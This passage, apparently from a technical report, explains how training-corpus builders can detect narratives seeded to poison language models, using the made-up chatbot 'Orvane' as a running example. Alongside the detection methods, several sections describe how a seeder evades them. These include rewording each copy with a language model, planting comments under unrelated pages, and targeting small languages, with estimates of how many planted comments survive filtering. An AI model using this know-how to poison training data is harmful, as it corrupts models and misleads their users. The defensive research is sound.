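Later checks can't recover a page that the first one discards. The stored-answer system missed seven paraphrases because their similarity fell below its initial threshold. Small judge models can add to the problem. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy differed from a 235-billion-parameter judge's by only 1.4% on average, but the small model more often rejected unusual rewordings. In Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's follow-up, some prompts that required the "same event" made models reject true matches over minor details.

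A builder can reunite the clusters by comparing the sentences written in step 2. Thirty clusters give 435 pairs of sentences, which a language model can judge for about a cent, and a plain sentence carries little of the original style. The sentences have to be specific, such as "Orvane passes users' messages to insurance companies". A vague sentence like "Orvane mistreats its users" would merge the insurance story with complaints about prices and outages.

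## Extracting claims and grouping documents by them

Checking each page against one sentence takes little compute, but someone has to write the sentence first. A person can do this by reading samples from a few hundred groups of pages, but not from every group in a web corpus. Claim extraction automates this work. A language model lists the statements each page makes, and a program groups the statements instead of the pages. This also helps when a page makes several claims, because a page embedding blends them into one list of numbers.

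### One article, step by step

Suppose a health blog publishes a six-sentence article about Orvane. The last column shows what an extractor built for fact-checking would do with each sentence.

| Sentence in the article | Statement that stands alone | Fact-checking extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of people now use Orvane. | Millions of people use the chatbot Orvane. | keeps it |
| It passes what they type to insurance companies. | Orvane passes its users' messages to insurance companies. | keeps it |
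| In March a woman in Leeds told it about chest pains, and within a week her premium doubled. | A woman in Leeds told Orvane about chest pains in March. Her insurance premium doubled within a week. | keeps both |
| Who else is reading your messages? | none | drops it |
| A company like that deserves nobody's trust. | Orvane's owner deserves nobody's trust. | drops it |
| In two years every chatbot will do the same. | In two years every chatbot will pass messages to insurers. | drops it |

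*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes an extractor of this kind, Claimify, which handles one sentence at a time. A language model first discards sentences with nothing verifiable and removes the unverifiable parts of others. It then uses the surrounding text to work out what words such as "it" refer to, and discards the sentence if readers would probably still disagree about its meaning. Finally, it splits what remains into separate claims.

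Each claim needs a link back to the page it came from. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a multi-document summarisation method that stores every claim with a word-for-word quotation and the document's identifier. A program then searches the page for the quotation and drops the claim if it finds no close enough match. The model never gives the quotation's position in the page, because models miscount positions.

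The remaining steps use tools from earlier sections. The program embeds the statements, retrieves the nearest neighbours of each, and uses a language model or an entailment test to confirm the matches. It then clusters the matching statements and looks up the pages they came from. Denials are still a problem with short statements, so the confirmation step has to distinguish "passes" from "does not pass".

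### What extractors leave out

Metropolitansky and Larson tested claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They split each answer's sentences into pieces of information and measured how many of the verifiable pieces the extracted claims covered. Claimify covered 87.6%, and an older method, VeriScore, covered 56.1%. About 99% of each method's claims followed from the source, so an extractor can be faithful to a text and still miss nearly half of its verifiable information.

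Other results on chatbot answers are even better. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 such answers and found only three missing. But chatbot answers are written in tidy, explicit sentences, unlike much of the text on the web.

In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, Chausson and Ross (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 extract claims from tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 football World Cup. It recovered 56% of the claims that a person found in a sample of the election tweets, and 63% for the World Cup. Those figures include loose matches; exact matches made up only 29% and 23%. The model read 30 tweets at once and looked for the main claims, so it might do better with one page at a time.

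Models do worse on company filings. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models find forward-looking claims in 50 stock-market filings. Recall ranged from 18% to 83%, and no model's precision reached 18%. Nine of the ten models were worst at finding claims about a company's organisation and culture. The poor results are partly due to models and annotators applying different criteria for what counts as a claim. When people had already marked the claims, the models sorted them into five categories with 57% to 77% accuracy.

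These results suggest using extraction to discover claims, not to count the pages that make them. An extractor with 56% recall would miss the accusation on 440 of 1,000 Orvane pages. But if its misses are independent, the chance that it misses the accusation on all of ten sampled pages is 0.44¹⁰, or about 0.03%. Once the extractor has found the accusation, a builder can check every page against that sentence. If every copy only implies the accusation, the misses won't be independent, and the extractor may never find it.

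### Where claim matching comes from

Fact-checkers see the same rumours repeatedly, so researchers first tried to save them work by searching a database of finished fact-checks for one that covered a new claim. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) extended the task to pairs of social-media messages and languages with few resources. The survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) gives the usual working definition: two claims match if the same fact-check can address both.

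The previous section explained why this definition fails for denials. It also breaks down for statements that no fact-check could settle, and seeded narratives can consist largely of those:

- **Opinions.** No evidence settles whether Orvane's owner deserves trust. Kannan and colleagues label claims like this "aspirational" when a company makes them about itself, because they lack a clear external test.
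- **Predictions.** The evidence about what chatbots will do in two years doesn't exist yet.
- **Insinuations.** A fact-checker might confirm that the woman in Leeds mentioned chest pains and that her premium doubled. Both statements could be true while the implied link between them is false.

Chausson and Ross define a claim more broadly, as a single-clause statement that makes a point or takes a side, whether or not anyone could check it. Their catalogue includes predictions such as "Trump will win the election" and opinions such as "Politics should stay out of football". Their prompt treats events as evidence, so the model must extract the accusation an event supports and leave out the event itself. Applied to the Leeds story, it might produce "Insurers punish people for what they tell Orvane", which is the blog's intended conclusion.

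This helps with insinuations, but it also makes the model more likely to infer claims that the text doesn't support. People judged about 12% of the tweet and claim pairs to be incorrect, mostly for this reason. In one case the model extracted "FIFA is corrupt" from a tweet that only blamed FIFA for enabling something. A builder could label inferred claims as such and never delete a page because of an inferred claim alone.

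For narratives, a better rule might be that two statements match if they lead a reader to the same conclusion about the same subject. Two predictions would also need to specify the same outcome and roughly the same date. People will disagree about some cases. When Chausson and Ross had two annotators judge whether tweets made particular claims, Cohen's kappa was 0.75. The broader rule also includes more ordinary opinion, since "AI will cost many people their jobs" is a prediction too.

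### Tests on 85,300 claims

The largest public test of claim clustering comes from fact-checkers' databases. In *MultiClaimNet*, Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga (2025) started with 204,000 fact-checked claims. They retrieved each claim's nearest neighbour and had three language models judge whether the pair made the same claim. If all three agreed, they linked the two claims. In a second round, they looked for missing links between the resulting groups. The final dataset has 85,300 claims in 78 languages, grouped into 30,900 clusters.

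Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, then trained an embedding model on 28,000 matching pairs from one half of this dataset, mostly about politics. They tested it on the other half, mostly about COVID-19, which has 42,400 claims in 15,988 clusters. The same embeddings gave very different results with different clustering methods:

| Method | How it forms clusters | Clusters found | Adjusted Rand index |
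|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | Repeatedly merges the two closest groups, up to a distance limit | 16,344 | 0.625 |
| Leiden | Looks for groups with unusually many links inside them | 11,859 | 0.371 |
| HDBSCAN | Looks for dense regions | 7,765 | 0.007 |

The choice of clustering method mattered far more than the special training. With agglomerative clustering, the original general-purpose model scored 0.610, and training raised this to 0.626. The gain was larger on a smaller dataset of 1,171 claims, from 0.644 to 0.762. Training mainly reunited claims that the original model had split between clusters. These split errors fell from 8,474 to 6,383, while wrong merges fell only from 3,495 to 3,258. The languages of the claims also affected the errors, which the next section covers.

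The average cluster in the test had 2.65 claims and the largest had 31, so the test can't show how these methods would handle a campaign with thousands of claims. HDBSCAN's score of 0.007 may understate how well it would do on one, because it looks for dense regions, which a thousand retellings of the Orvane story might form but two or three claims hardly can. On the two small datasets, where clusters averaged about six claims, it scored 0.847 and 0.685.

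The dataset also includes only claims that its builders could link to another claim. In a web corpus, many claims would have no match, and each would be another chance for a false match. The training method also assumes small clusters, because it treats all the other claims in a batch as different from the current training pair. Treating them as different would often be wrong if one campaign supplied a large share of the data.

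### How one false match joins two clusters

If claim A matches B, and B matches C, the simplest approach puts all three in one cluster. Panchendrarajan and colleagues built their dataset this way. But A and C may have little in common. For example, "Orvane passes messages to insurers" might match "Orvane shares private data", which might match "Orvane leaked its users' passwords". This problem, called chaining, gets much worse as clusters grow.

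If two clusters, one about insurers and one about outages, contain 1,000 claims each, there are a million pairs with one claim from each cluster. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of these pairs creates 10,000 false links, and one is enough to join the clusters. With three claims in each cluster, there are nine such pairs, and the chance of any false link is about 9%. A judge that looks reliable on a benchmark of tiny clusters could therefore merge all the large ones.

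Comparing only near neighbours reduces the number of false links but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the program retrieves 20 neighbours for each of the 2,000 claims, and one in 20 belongs to the other cluster. That gives 2,000 cross-cluster pairs, and a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of them creates about 20 false links. If the judge compared all million cross-cluster pairs, it could wrongly accept only about one in 20 million to have a 95% chance of keeping the clusters apart.

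Panchendrarajan and colleagues required all three language models to agree because looser rules caused wrong merges. If each model wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, independently of the others, all three would wrongly accept one pair in a million. That would still leave one false link, on average, between the two Orvane clusters. In practice the models would tend to make the same mistakes, so there would be more false links.

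Some chains form even though every match is correct. A sentence that mentions both the insurers and the outages, for example, correctly matches claims in both clusters. Splitting sentences into single claims before matching removes this one cause of chaining. Chaining caused by vague claims is harder to prevent. The largest cluster in the dataset has 54 claims about Russian attacks in Ukraine, and the dataset's builders warn that these claims may refer to different events.

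Average linkage merges two clusters only if the mean similarity of all the pairs between them reaches a threshold. Suppose the 10,000 wrongly accepted pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and the other 990,000 have 0.5. The mean is 0.504, far below a threshold of 0.8, so the clusters stay separate.

However, average linkage can split a real narrative. If the news reports and short stories about Orvane have a mean similarity of 0.75, they stay apart too. Chausson and Ross used average linkage on the election claims, which produced 1,022 clusters with enough tweets to keep. They then merged duplicates and split overly broad clusters by hand, which left 594. The drop suggests that many claims had been split across several clusters. The agglomerative method that scored 0.625 used Ward linkage, which tends to produce compact clusters, so its score is weak evidence about average linkage.

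Community detection, the approach behind Leiden, tolerates some false links. If a judge finds 60% of the true matches, each Orvane cluster has about 300,000 internal links, compared with 10,000 between the two, so the method would normally separate the two clusters. But a resolution setting controls how fine the groups are, and in the *Claim2Vec* test, Leiden still merged many claims that shared only a broad topic.

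Average linkage on billions of claims would take too many comparisons. A builder can first link near neighbours, which takes far fewer, and then apply average linkage inside each connected group. Reading the least similar pairs in the largest clusters quickly shows whether chaining has occurred.

### Claims that change as they spread

Chaining can be useful because retellings of one claim can drift far from the original. In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) studied 446,829 English-language tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories over almost three years. They linked pairs of posts with a cosine similarity above 0.88 and treated each connected group as one claim, so the wording could change without limit as long as each version stayed close to another in the group.

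Posts linked only through other posts were less similar the further apart in time they were, with most of the decline over the first 30 days. A detector that compares every page with one early version would therefore miss more of the later versions as time passed.

Claims whose wording changed more also lasted longer. Cheng and colleagues measured how much the wording of claims changed during their first day, using only claims that survived that day. Those that changed more than the median lasted 27% longer than those that didn't change at all, after adjustment for the number of posts, likes, retweets and followers. Claims with smaller changes didn't last longer than unchanged ones. The median change was a cosine distance of only 0.006, so even the "high drift" group may include quite small edits.

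This doesn't establish that rewording makes a claim last longer. Chaining could produce some of the same pattern, since a group that has absorbed a second claim will contain more varied wording and will probably last longer. Cheng and colleagues chose their threshold partly by reading 20 of the most dissimilar pairs at each setting, which reduces this risk but can't rule it out. Grouping can also err in the other direction, because a claim that changes too abruptly starts a new group, and the old one appears to end. People reword a story as they pass it on, but someone seeding a story with a language model can produce every version on the same day.

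Some versions of a story replace one of its details. According to Cheng and colleagues, early versions of the story that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory named one in Wuhan, and later versions named laboratories in Canada and the United States. These are different claims, because a fact-check of one wouldn't settle the others, but someone building a detector may want to see them together. Cheng and colleagues had a language model record who acts, what they do and to whom. A detector using the same fields could find that "Orvane passes messages to insurers" and "Orvane passes messages to employers" differ only in the recipient, and a person could then decide whether they belong together.

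### From claims back to pages

Each cluster of claims gives a list of pages, and one page can be on several lists. Grouping all pages that share any claim would cause chaining again, this time between documents. For example, the claim "Millions of people use Orvane" would connect pages that make the accusation to pages that deny it and to product reviews that mention it. Background facts like this should not link pages.

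A builder can find which claims form a narrative by counting how often they appear on the same page. Suppose 20,000 pages discuss Orvane, 1,000 of them make the insurance claim and 300 mention a secret contract. If the two claims were unrelated, about 15 pages would make both (1,000 × 300 / 20,000). If 200 pages do, the claims probably belong to one story. The comparison should use only pages about Orvane, because across a billion pages almost any two claims about the same chatbot would seem strongly linked.

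The result is a table of pages and the claims they make. A page with the contract and a page with the doubled premium may carry parts of one narrative even if they share no claim, because other pages in the table make both claims. The table doesn't show who wrote the pages, and an ordinary news story would produce the same pattern.

### The cost for a billion pages

The estimates below assume that each page has 1,000 tokens, 40 sentences and 20 claims. They use the price quoted earlier for Qwen 3.6 Plus, $0.17 per million input tokens, and assume a price of $1 per million output tokens.

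| Step, applied to every page | Further assumptions | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the page | Small model, at the rate estimated earlier | $11,000 |
| Extract claims in one call | 1,500 tokens in, 500 out | $755,000 |
| Extract claims sentence by sentence, as Claimify does | 90 calls of 1,200 tokens, output not counted | $18 million |
| Confirm 20 neighbours for each claim | 150 tokens per pair, output not counted | $10 million |

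A large developer could afford the single-call extraction, but confirming the matches costs far more, and storing the 20 billion claim embeddings would take about 60 terabytes. It makes sense to use a language model only where cheaper tests have found something odd.

Small models can do some of the claim extraction. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on labels from three language models. It identified claim sentences in scientific papers about as well as the three models' majority vote. Measured against human labels, the classifier had a kappa of 0.81 and the majority vote 0.78. The classifier found 89% of the claims in results and later sections but only 62% in abstracts and conclusions, a weakness it seems to have inherited from the language models.

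*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter model to extract claims from peer reviews, partly because this stage handles the most text. The model had an F1 score of 0.707, compared with 0.915 for GPT-5-mini. Most of the gap was in recall, which is tolerable when the aim is to find a claim that many pages repeat.

A funnel for a whole corpus could work like this:

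1. Embed every page and group the pages loosely.
2. Flag large groups whose pages have similar embeddings but share few word sequences. These are either popular subjects or reworded stories.
3. Extract claims from 30 pages in each flagged group, including opinions and predictions.
4. If one claim recurs in a group's sample, extract claims from all the group's pages, then match and cluster them.
5. Search the whole corpus for the main claims, to find pages that the first step put elsewhere.

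Suppose the second step flags 1% of pages, in 10,000 groups of 1,000. Reading 30 pages from each group would cost about $230. If a tenth of the groups go further, extracting all their claims would cost about $755 and confirming the matches about $10,000. With the initial embedding, the total would be roughly $22,000.

Simple rules can further reduce the number of claims to process. *DecomposeRL*, for instance, used rules on length, evidence and named entities to cut about 155,000 claims to 76,000 before running any fact-checking model. Sampling within groups also helps the language model recover more claims. When Chausson and Ross gave it tweets on similar subjects from the same community, it recovered 56% and 63% of the claims in the two datasets, compared with 48% and 51% when they mixed the tweets at random.

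This funnel can miss a campaign that is too small to form a large group, or whose pages each spend only one paragraph on the story. Random sampling doesn't help, since a million pages from a corpus of a billion would include on average only one of 1,000 Orvane pages. Listing subjects that a seeder might target and extracting claims from every page about them works better. Doing this for the 20,000 pages about Orvane would cost about $15.

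## Finding the same narrative across languages

The German translation of the Orvane seed shares only the words "Chatbot Orvane" with the original, so MinHash with shingles of three or more words gives the pair a similarity of zero. A Russian or Pashto translation would probably not share even the name, because it would be written in a different script. Rewording a page within one language takes some care, but any ordinary translation completely hides the page from a method that compares wording.

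Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, tested BM25, a standard search method that ranks pages by the words they share with a query. With English queries and Chinese pages, BM25 put the right page in its top ten 0% of the time on two test collections and 7.1% of the time on a third.

### Why builders deduplicate one language at a time

Comparing wording finds almost no matches between languages, so corpus builders lose little by comparing pages only within each language, and they save a lot of computing. They can also adapt their rules to each language. Alrashed and Orabona built separate Arabic, Turkish and Hindi collections, each from at least five existing sources. They dropped pages with too little text in the expected script, relaxed the punctuation rules for Arabic, and then ran MinHash within each language. This cut the Arabic pages from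 283.4 million to 178.9 million, the Turkish from 394.0 million to 219.1 million and the Hindi from 99.6 million to 59.6 million. If a seeder published one Orvane page in all three languages, a copy would remain in each collection.

Other multilingual corpora follow the same plan. *FineWeb2* runs MinHash separately on each language, with different software to split text into words, since languages such as Chinese don't put spaces between them. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which covers almost 200 languages, compares pages across all crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese. For those three, it compares pages only within each crawl to save computing. *PashtoCorp* (2026), a single-language corpus, uses only exact hashing.

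Language classifiers also make mistakes. When fluent readers checked samples of HPLT 3.0, 66–75% of the pages labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. Two near-copies of a Serbian page could end up in different collections, so MinHash would never compare them.

### How translated pairs align embeddings

A multilingual embedding model should give a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding. Developers usually train it with the contrastive loss described earlier, using the translation as the matching text. This training can make a large difference even with few examples. Goworek and colleagues started with XLM-R, which was pretrained on 100 languages but not trained for search. On a collection of passages in 14 languages, it ranked the right passage in the top 100 for 1.6% of queries. After training on at most 1,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages,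 that figure rose to 68%.

*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta, 2026) extended this approach to 4,200 language varieties, while most such models cover 100 to 200. The researchers first trained a model to translate among 200 languages. They then trained it to place translations close together and to keep them apart from nearly correct translations. For the remaining languages, they used this model as a teacher and trained a student model to give each sentence the same embedding that the teacher gave the sentence's translation.

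The model made half as many errors as the best earlier models when matching translations in 200 languages, and a fifteenth as many in 1,560 languages. But the larger test used Bible text, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would recognize the same accusation against a chatbot in different languages.

### Language can outweigh meaning

Without such training, embeddings tend to cluster by language. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took embeddings directly from LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model. They compared each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in its own language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. On average, the distance to a translation was 85.6% of the distance to an unrelated sentence.

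Purpose-built embedding models should do better than this. Lin and colleagues traced much of the error to differences between languages in the model's internal representations. They averaged the representations of a sentence across 15 languages and subtracted that average from each version. The remainder mostly reflected the language, so they found the main directions in which it varied and removed them from the representations. This raised the score for matching English sentences with translations in over 200 languages from 25.4 to 49.4 out of 100. Earlier methods make a similar correction to finished embeddings, which a builder could try without embedding the corpus again.

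A score of 49.4 still leaves many translations unmatched, probably because the model represents many of these languages poorly. Trained models are also weak on some language pairs. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, English–Spanish was generally the easiest pair and Arabic–Russian the hardest. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga give an example in which BGE-M3, a widely used multilingual model, separated the Serbo-Croatian version of a claim from the Spanish and English ones.

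### Why one threshold fails

Similarity scores have a different range for each pair of languages. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, had to correct for this when they compared language models' written reasoning in seven languages. For each language pair they estimated a floor, the average similarity of unrelated sentences, and a ceiling, a high value among sentences paired with their own translations. They then rescaled each raw similarity *c*:

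*c*′ = (*c* − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

Suppose the floor and ceiling are 0.10 and 0.90 for English and German, but 0.35 and 0.75 for English and Pashto. A raw threshold of 0.8 would miss nearly all the Pashto translations. Lowering it to 0.7 would catch some of them, but would also let in much looser German matches. A rescaled threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a raw similarity of 0.74 for German and 0.67 for Pashto.

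These numbers are invented, but a builder can estimate the real ones automatically from random sentences and machine translations. With 46 languages, there are 1,035 pairs, too many to label by hand. Sun and colleagues caution that rescaling aligns only the two ends of the range, so a score of 0.6 may still mean different things for different language pairs.

People who search the web for translated sentences use another correction. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018) gives an example of a wrong pair with a higher cosine similarity than a correct one. It instead compares each pair's similarity with the two sentences' average similarity to their nearest neighbours. *WikiMatrix* (2019) used the ratio of the two, called the margin, to search 1,620 language pairs, where a single cosine threshold would have been especially hard to choose.

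The margin suits translations that have only one true match, but it could fail badly on a campaign, because each copy looks less unusual as the number of copies grows. If a Pashto translation has a similarity of 0.85 to the Orvane seed and its nearest neighbours average 0.50, the margin is 1.7. If the seeder has published 1,000 Pashto versions, the neighbours are also copies and might average 0.84, which cuts the margin to 1.01. Rescaling avoids this problem because its floor comes from unrelated text.

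### Embedding directly or translating first

A builder can embed every page in its original language, or translate everything into English and compare the translations. The best public comparison of these approaches comes from a competition that Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) organised and described in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*. Given a social media post, each system had to find a matching claim in a database of fact-checks. The score is the share of posts with at least one correct claim in the top ten results. In the monolingual track, the post and the claims were in the same language. In the crosslingual track, the systems searched claims in every language.

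| System | Text it compared | Monolingual | Crosslingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI (winner) | no description published | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| RACAI | originals | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| TIFIN India | English translations | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| E5-Large, no further training | originals | 0.859 | 0.637 |
| GTR-T5-Large, no further training | English translations | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| BM25 | English translations | 0.812 | 0.603 |

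The winner's ten-point drop is only a rough measure of the language barrier. The crosslingual systems searched 272,447 claims, while the monolingual pools ranged from 583 claims in Thai to 145,287 in English. The winner scored 0.916 on the English pool, so part of the drop probably comes from having more claims to search. But 36% of the crosslingual test pairs matched texts in the same language, which made that track easier. Of the 3,399 pairs that crossed languages, all but 90 had English on one side, so the test provides almost no evidence about matching, say, a Latvian page with a Turkish one.

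Among the systems with no further training, the one that used translations had a far smaller drop in performance in the crosslingual track. Training on matching claims closed that gap. RACAI's single embedding model did slightly better than TIFIN India's pipeline, which translated with one language model and re-ranked the results with another.

Goworek and colleagues also found little benefit from translation for their best embedding model. Translating the pages into English changed its recall from 82.6% to 84.7% on one collection and from 98.3% to 93.9% on another. They left the queries in their original languages, though, whereas someone looking for duplicates would translate both documents.

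The difference in cost is much larger. HPLT 3.0 has about 13 trillion tokens in languages other than English. At the prices assumed in the previous section, translating them with a language model would cost about $15 million, while embedding them with a small model would cost about $140,000. Specialised translation software may cost less, but it makes its own mistakes. One free tool that Goworek and colleagues tried failed on three pages with a lot of English mixed in.

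It makes sense to embed the originals first, with a loose threshold rescaled for each language pair, and translate only the groups that look suspicious. Claim extraction can include the translation with little extra work if the prompt tells the model to write every claim in English. The builder should keep the original sentence beside each claim, because a translation that drops a "not" turns a denial into an accusation.

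### What a cluster in many languages may be

Most translated text on the web has nothing to do with a campaign. In *DocHPLT*, O'Brien, Malik and colleagues (2025) found 124 million pairs of matching documents between English and 50 other languages. Rumours also cross languages, and about half of the claim clusters that Panchendrarajan and colleagues assembled contain more than one language.

A builder can start to separate the possibilities by checking how much of each page matches. O'Brien and colleagues use alignment density, the number of matching sentence pairs divided by the number of sentences in the longer document. If two 40-sentence pages have 36 matching pairs, the density is 0.9. If two unconnected writers make the same accusation in pages of that length, perhaps two sentences match, a density of 0.05.

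| What the cluster is | Likely alignment | Another clue |
|---|---|---|
| Translated campaign | High, unless a model retells the story in each language | The same sites share many other stories |
| Wire story | High, with cuts | A news agency's name |
| Encyclopedia article | High if translated, low if written separately | A known site |
| Scripture or a proverb | High for scripture, one sentence for a proverb | A match in a list of known texts |
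| Independent agreement | Low | Different examples and reasons |

Encyclopedias and scripture are the easiest to exclude. In 70% of the 1,868 language-script pairs in *FineWeb2*, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In a search across all languages, some of the largest clusters may well consist of Bible verses.

Alignment can't distinguish a translated campaign from a wire story, because the versions of each come from a common source. A seeder can also make a campaign's versions align as loosely as independent opinions by having a language model write the story afresh in each language. Alignment varies even among ordinary translations. Among the documents that O'Brien and colleagues matched, average density was 0.15 for Marathi and 0.45 for Afrikaans, so a single cutoff would again treat languages differently.

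### Why small languages are the easiest targets

*FineWeb2* has about 484,000 documents in Pashto, while its English counterpart has about 24 billion. A thousand Orvane pages would add 0.2% to the Pashto documents, about 50,000 times the percentage they would add to the English ones. Only 203 of the 1,868 language-script combinations in *FineWeb2* have at least 10,000 documents. In any of the others, the same thousand pages would make up more than 9% of the total.

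The number of copies may matter more than their share, but a small language is still vulnerable because it may have no other pages about Orvane to contradict the seeder. It's less clear how much a claim learned in Pashto would affect answers in English.

Developers often sample small languages more heavily than their share of the available text, so that the model learns them at all. This can increase the model's exposure to each page in those languages. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a small model for classifying and embedding text in 46 languages, makes each non-English language's share of training proportional to the square root of its available tokens. A language with a hundredth of the text therefore gets a tenth of the share, and each of its pages is used ten times as often. In the first stage of training, Russian had 4.7% of the training tokens and Yiddish 0.05%, so under the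 square-root rule each Yiddish page counted roughly 90 times as much as a Russian one.

Assistants in the Latvian election study retrieved hostile sources far more often in Russian than in Latvian, so a language's size alone doesn't determine where propaganda appears. But embedding models are usually weakest in small languages, which makes campaigns in those languages harder to find.

One advantage of a small corpus is that a builder can afford to extract claims from all of it. At the previous section's rates, doing this for every Pashto page in *FineWeb2* would cost about $365. The builder would still need Pashto speakers to check a sample, since the extraction model may know the language poorly too.

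## Finding a seeded passage inside otherwise original pages

A seeder can place short passages about Orvane on other people's web pages. They can post comments under thousands of articles on hiking, baking or tax, offer blogs a guest paragraph, or pay for a sponsored aside. The host pages have different authors and subjects, and share only that one short passage, reworded each time. Extracting the claims from every page might find it, but would cost $755,000 for a billion pages by the earlier estimate. The cheaper methods compare whole pages, and a passage this short barely affects the comparison.

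### How many planted comments reach a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for comment sections. To avoid spamming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own texts, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3.

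| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, and adding a duplicate filter made no difference. Having GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds to get them past the filters didn't help much, probably because the filters score the whole page and a short comment hardly changes the score.

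The final rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. That rate applies to random pages, but a seeder can pick pages that have comment sections. About 4% of comments posted on those pages would end up in the corpus, so 25,000 comments would leave roughly 1,000 copies.

On real sites, moderators and spam filters, which archived pages lack, would probably block many of the comments. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% had forms that accept comments without an account.

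Automated advertising is not a workable way to seed a passage. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots, because browsers load them by script after the page arrives. They did not test sponsored text that a site's own staff put in the page, which might still work.

Most planted claims survive rewriting by a language model. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote 300 pages one paragraph at a time, 65.3% still made the planted claim. A builder should search for repeated passages before rewriting the pages, because rewriting gives each copy new wording.

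### How a long page dilutes a short passage

Suppose a page's embedding is an average of two parts, with weight *w* on the shared passage and 1 − *w* on everything else. If the remaining text on two pages is unrelated, the pages' cosine similarity is:

*w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

The numerator is *w*² because only the shared passage contributes to the match. The denominator is the squared length of each averaged embedding. For a 40-word comment, the formula gives:

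| Text around and including the comment | *w* | Similarity of two such texts |
|---|---|---|
| 800 words | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 200 words | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 words | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 80 words | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 50 words | 0.8 | 0.94 |

To reach a threshold of 0.85, the passage would have to make up about 70% of each page.

The formula assumes that the passage has the same embedding on every page, that its weight equals its share of the words, and that unrelated texts have a similarity of exactly 0. Real models violate all three assumptions. Many give more weight to a page's opening, so a comment at the bottom may have less weight than its share of the words.

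Unrelated texts tend to have some similarity. If that baseline is 0.3, two 800-word pages with the same comment score about 0.32, but the comment accounts for only 0.002 of that score, which is too small a difference for any threshold to pick out.

Comparing wording fails for the same reason. A 40-word comment has 36 five-word shingles and an 800-word page has 796, so two such pages that share only the comment have a Jaccard similarity of 0.02. MinHash would almost never compare them.

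### Searching for repeated strings

A builder can search for any long run of text that occurs twice, ignoring page boundaries. The usual tool is a suffix array, which *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) applied to training corpora. The program joins all documents into one sequence and sorts every position alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", this gives "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Repeated text ends up side by side, as "ana" and "anana" do because both start with "ana", so a single pass comparing neighbours finds every repeat.

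The method needs a minimum length, or it would return every common phrase. The 2021 paper set it at 50 tokens, about the length of Graf and colleagues' average comment, so many comments would fall just short. *Olmo 3* requires 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English, which excludes nearly all comments of this kind.

Suffix arrays used to take a long time to build. *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that indexed 198 billion tokens in 23 minutes on one GPU server. Such a server could handle about 420 billion tokens at once, so a ten-trillion-token corpus would have to be split into about 24 parts. A search within one part misses copies in the others.

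Splitting the corpus hides small campaigns more than large ones. *Olmo 3* split its corpus into 56 parts. If a seeded passage appears on 1,000 pages, each part has about 18 copies. If it appears on ten pages, a given copy has only a 15% chance of sharing its part with another.

Hashing each paragraph is simpler and catches shorter repeats. *Dolma* (2024) describes removing 18.7% of a corpus's paragraphs this way, mainly to get rid of boilerplate such as author bylines. The method would also remove a repeated comment of any length if it forms its own paragraph and every copy is identical.

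Suffix-array matching and paragraph hashing catch only verbatim inserts. Changing one word in the middle of a 50-token comment leaves two matching runs of about 25 tokens each, which are too short for the suffix array to flag, and it also changes the paragraph's hash. A seeder can avoid both methods at almost no cost by having a language model write each comment afresh.

### Containment and fingerprints

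Light edits are easier to find with containment, which measures how much of a short text appears in a longer one. If *A* is the set of shingles in the passage and *B* the set in the page:

*C*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared shingles by the number of distinct shingles in both texts combined, so a long page lowers it. Containment divides by the number of distinct shingles in the passage alone. A 40-word comment copied verbatim has a containment of 1 however long the page is, and a comment with one word in ten changed has a containment of about 0.59.

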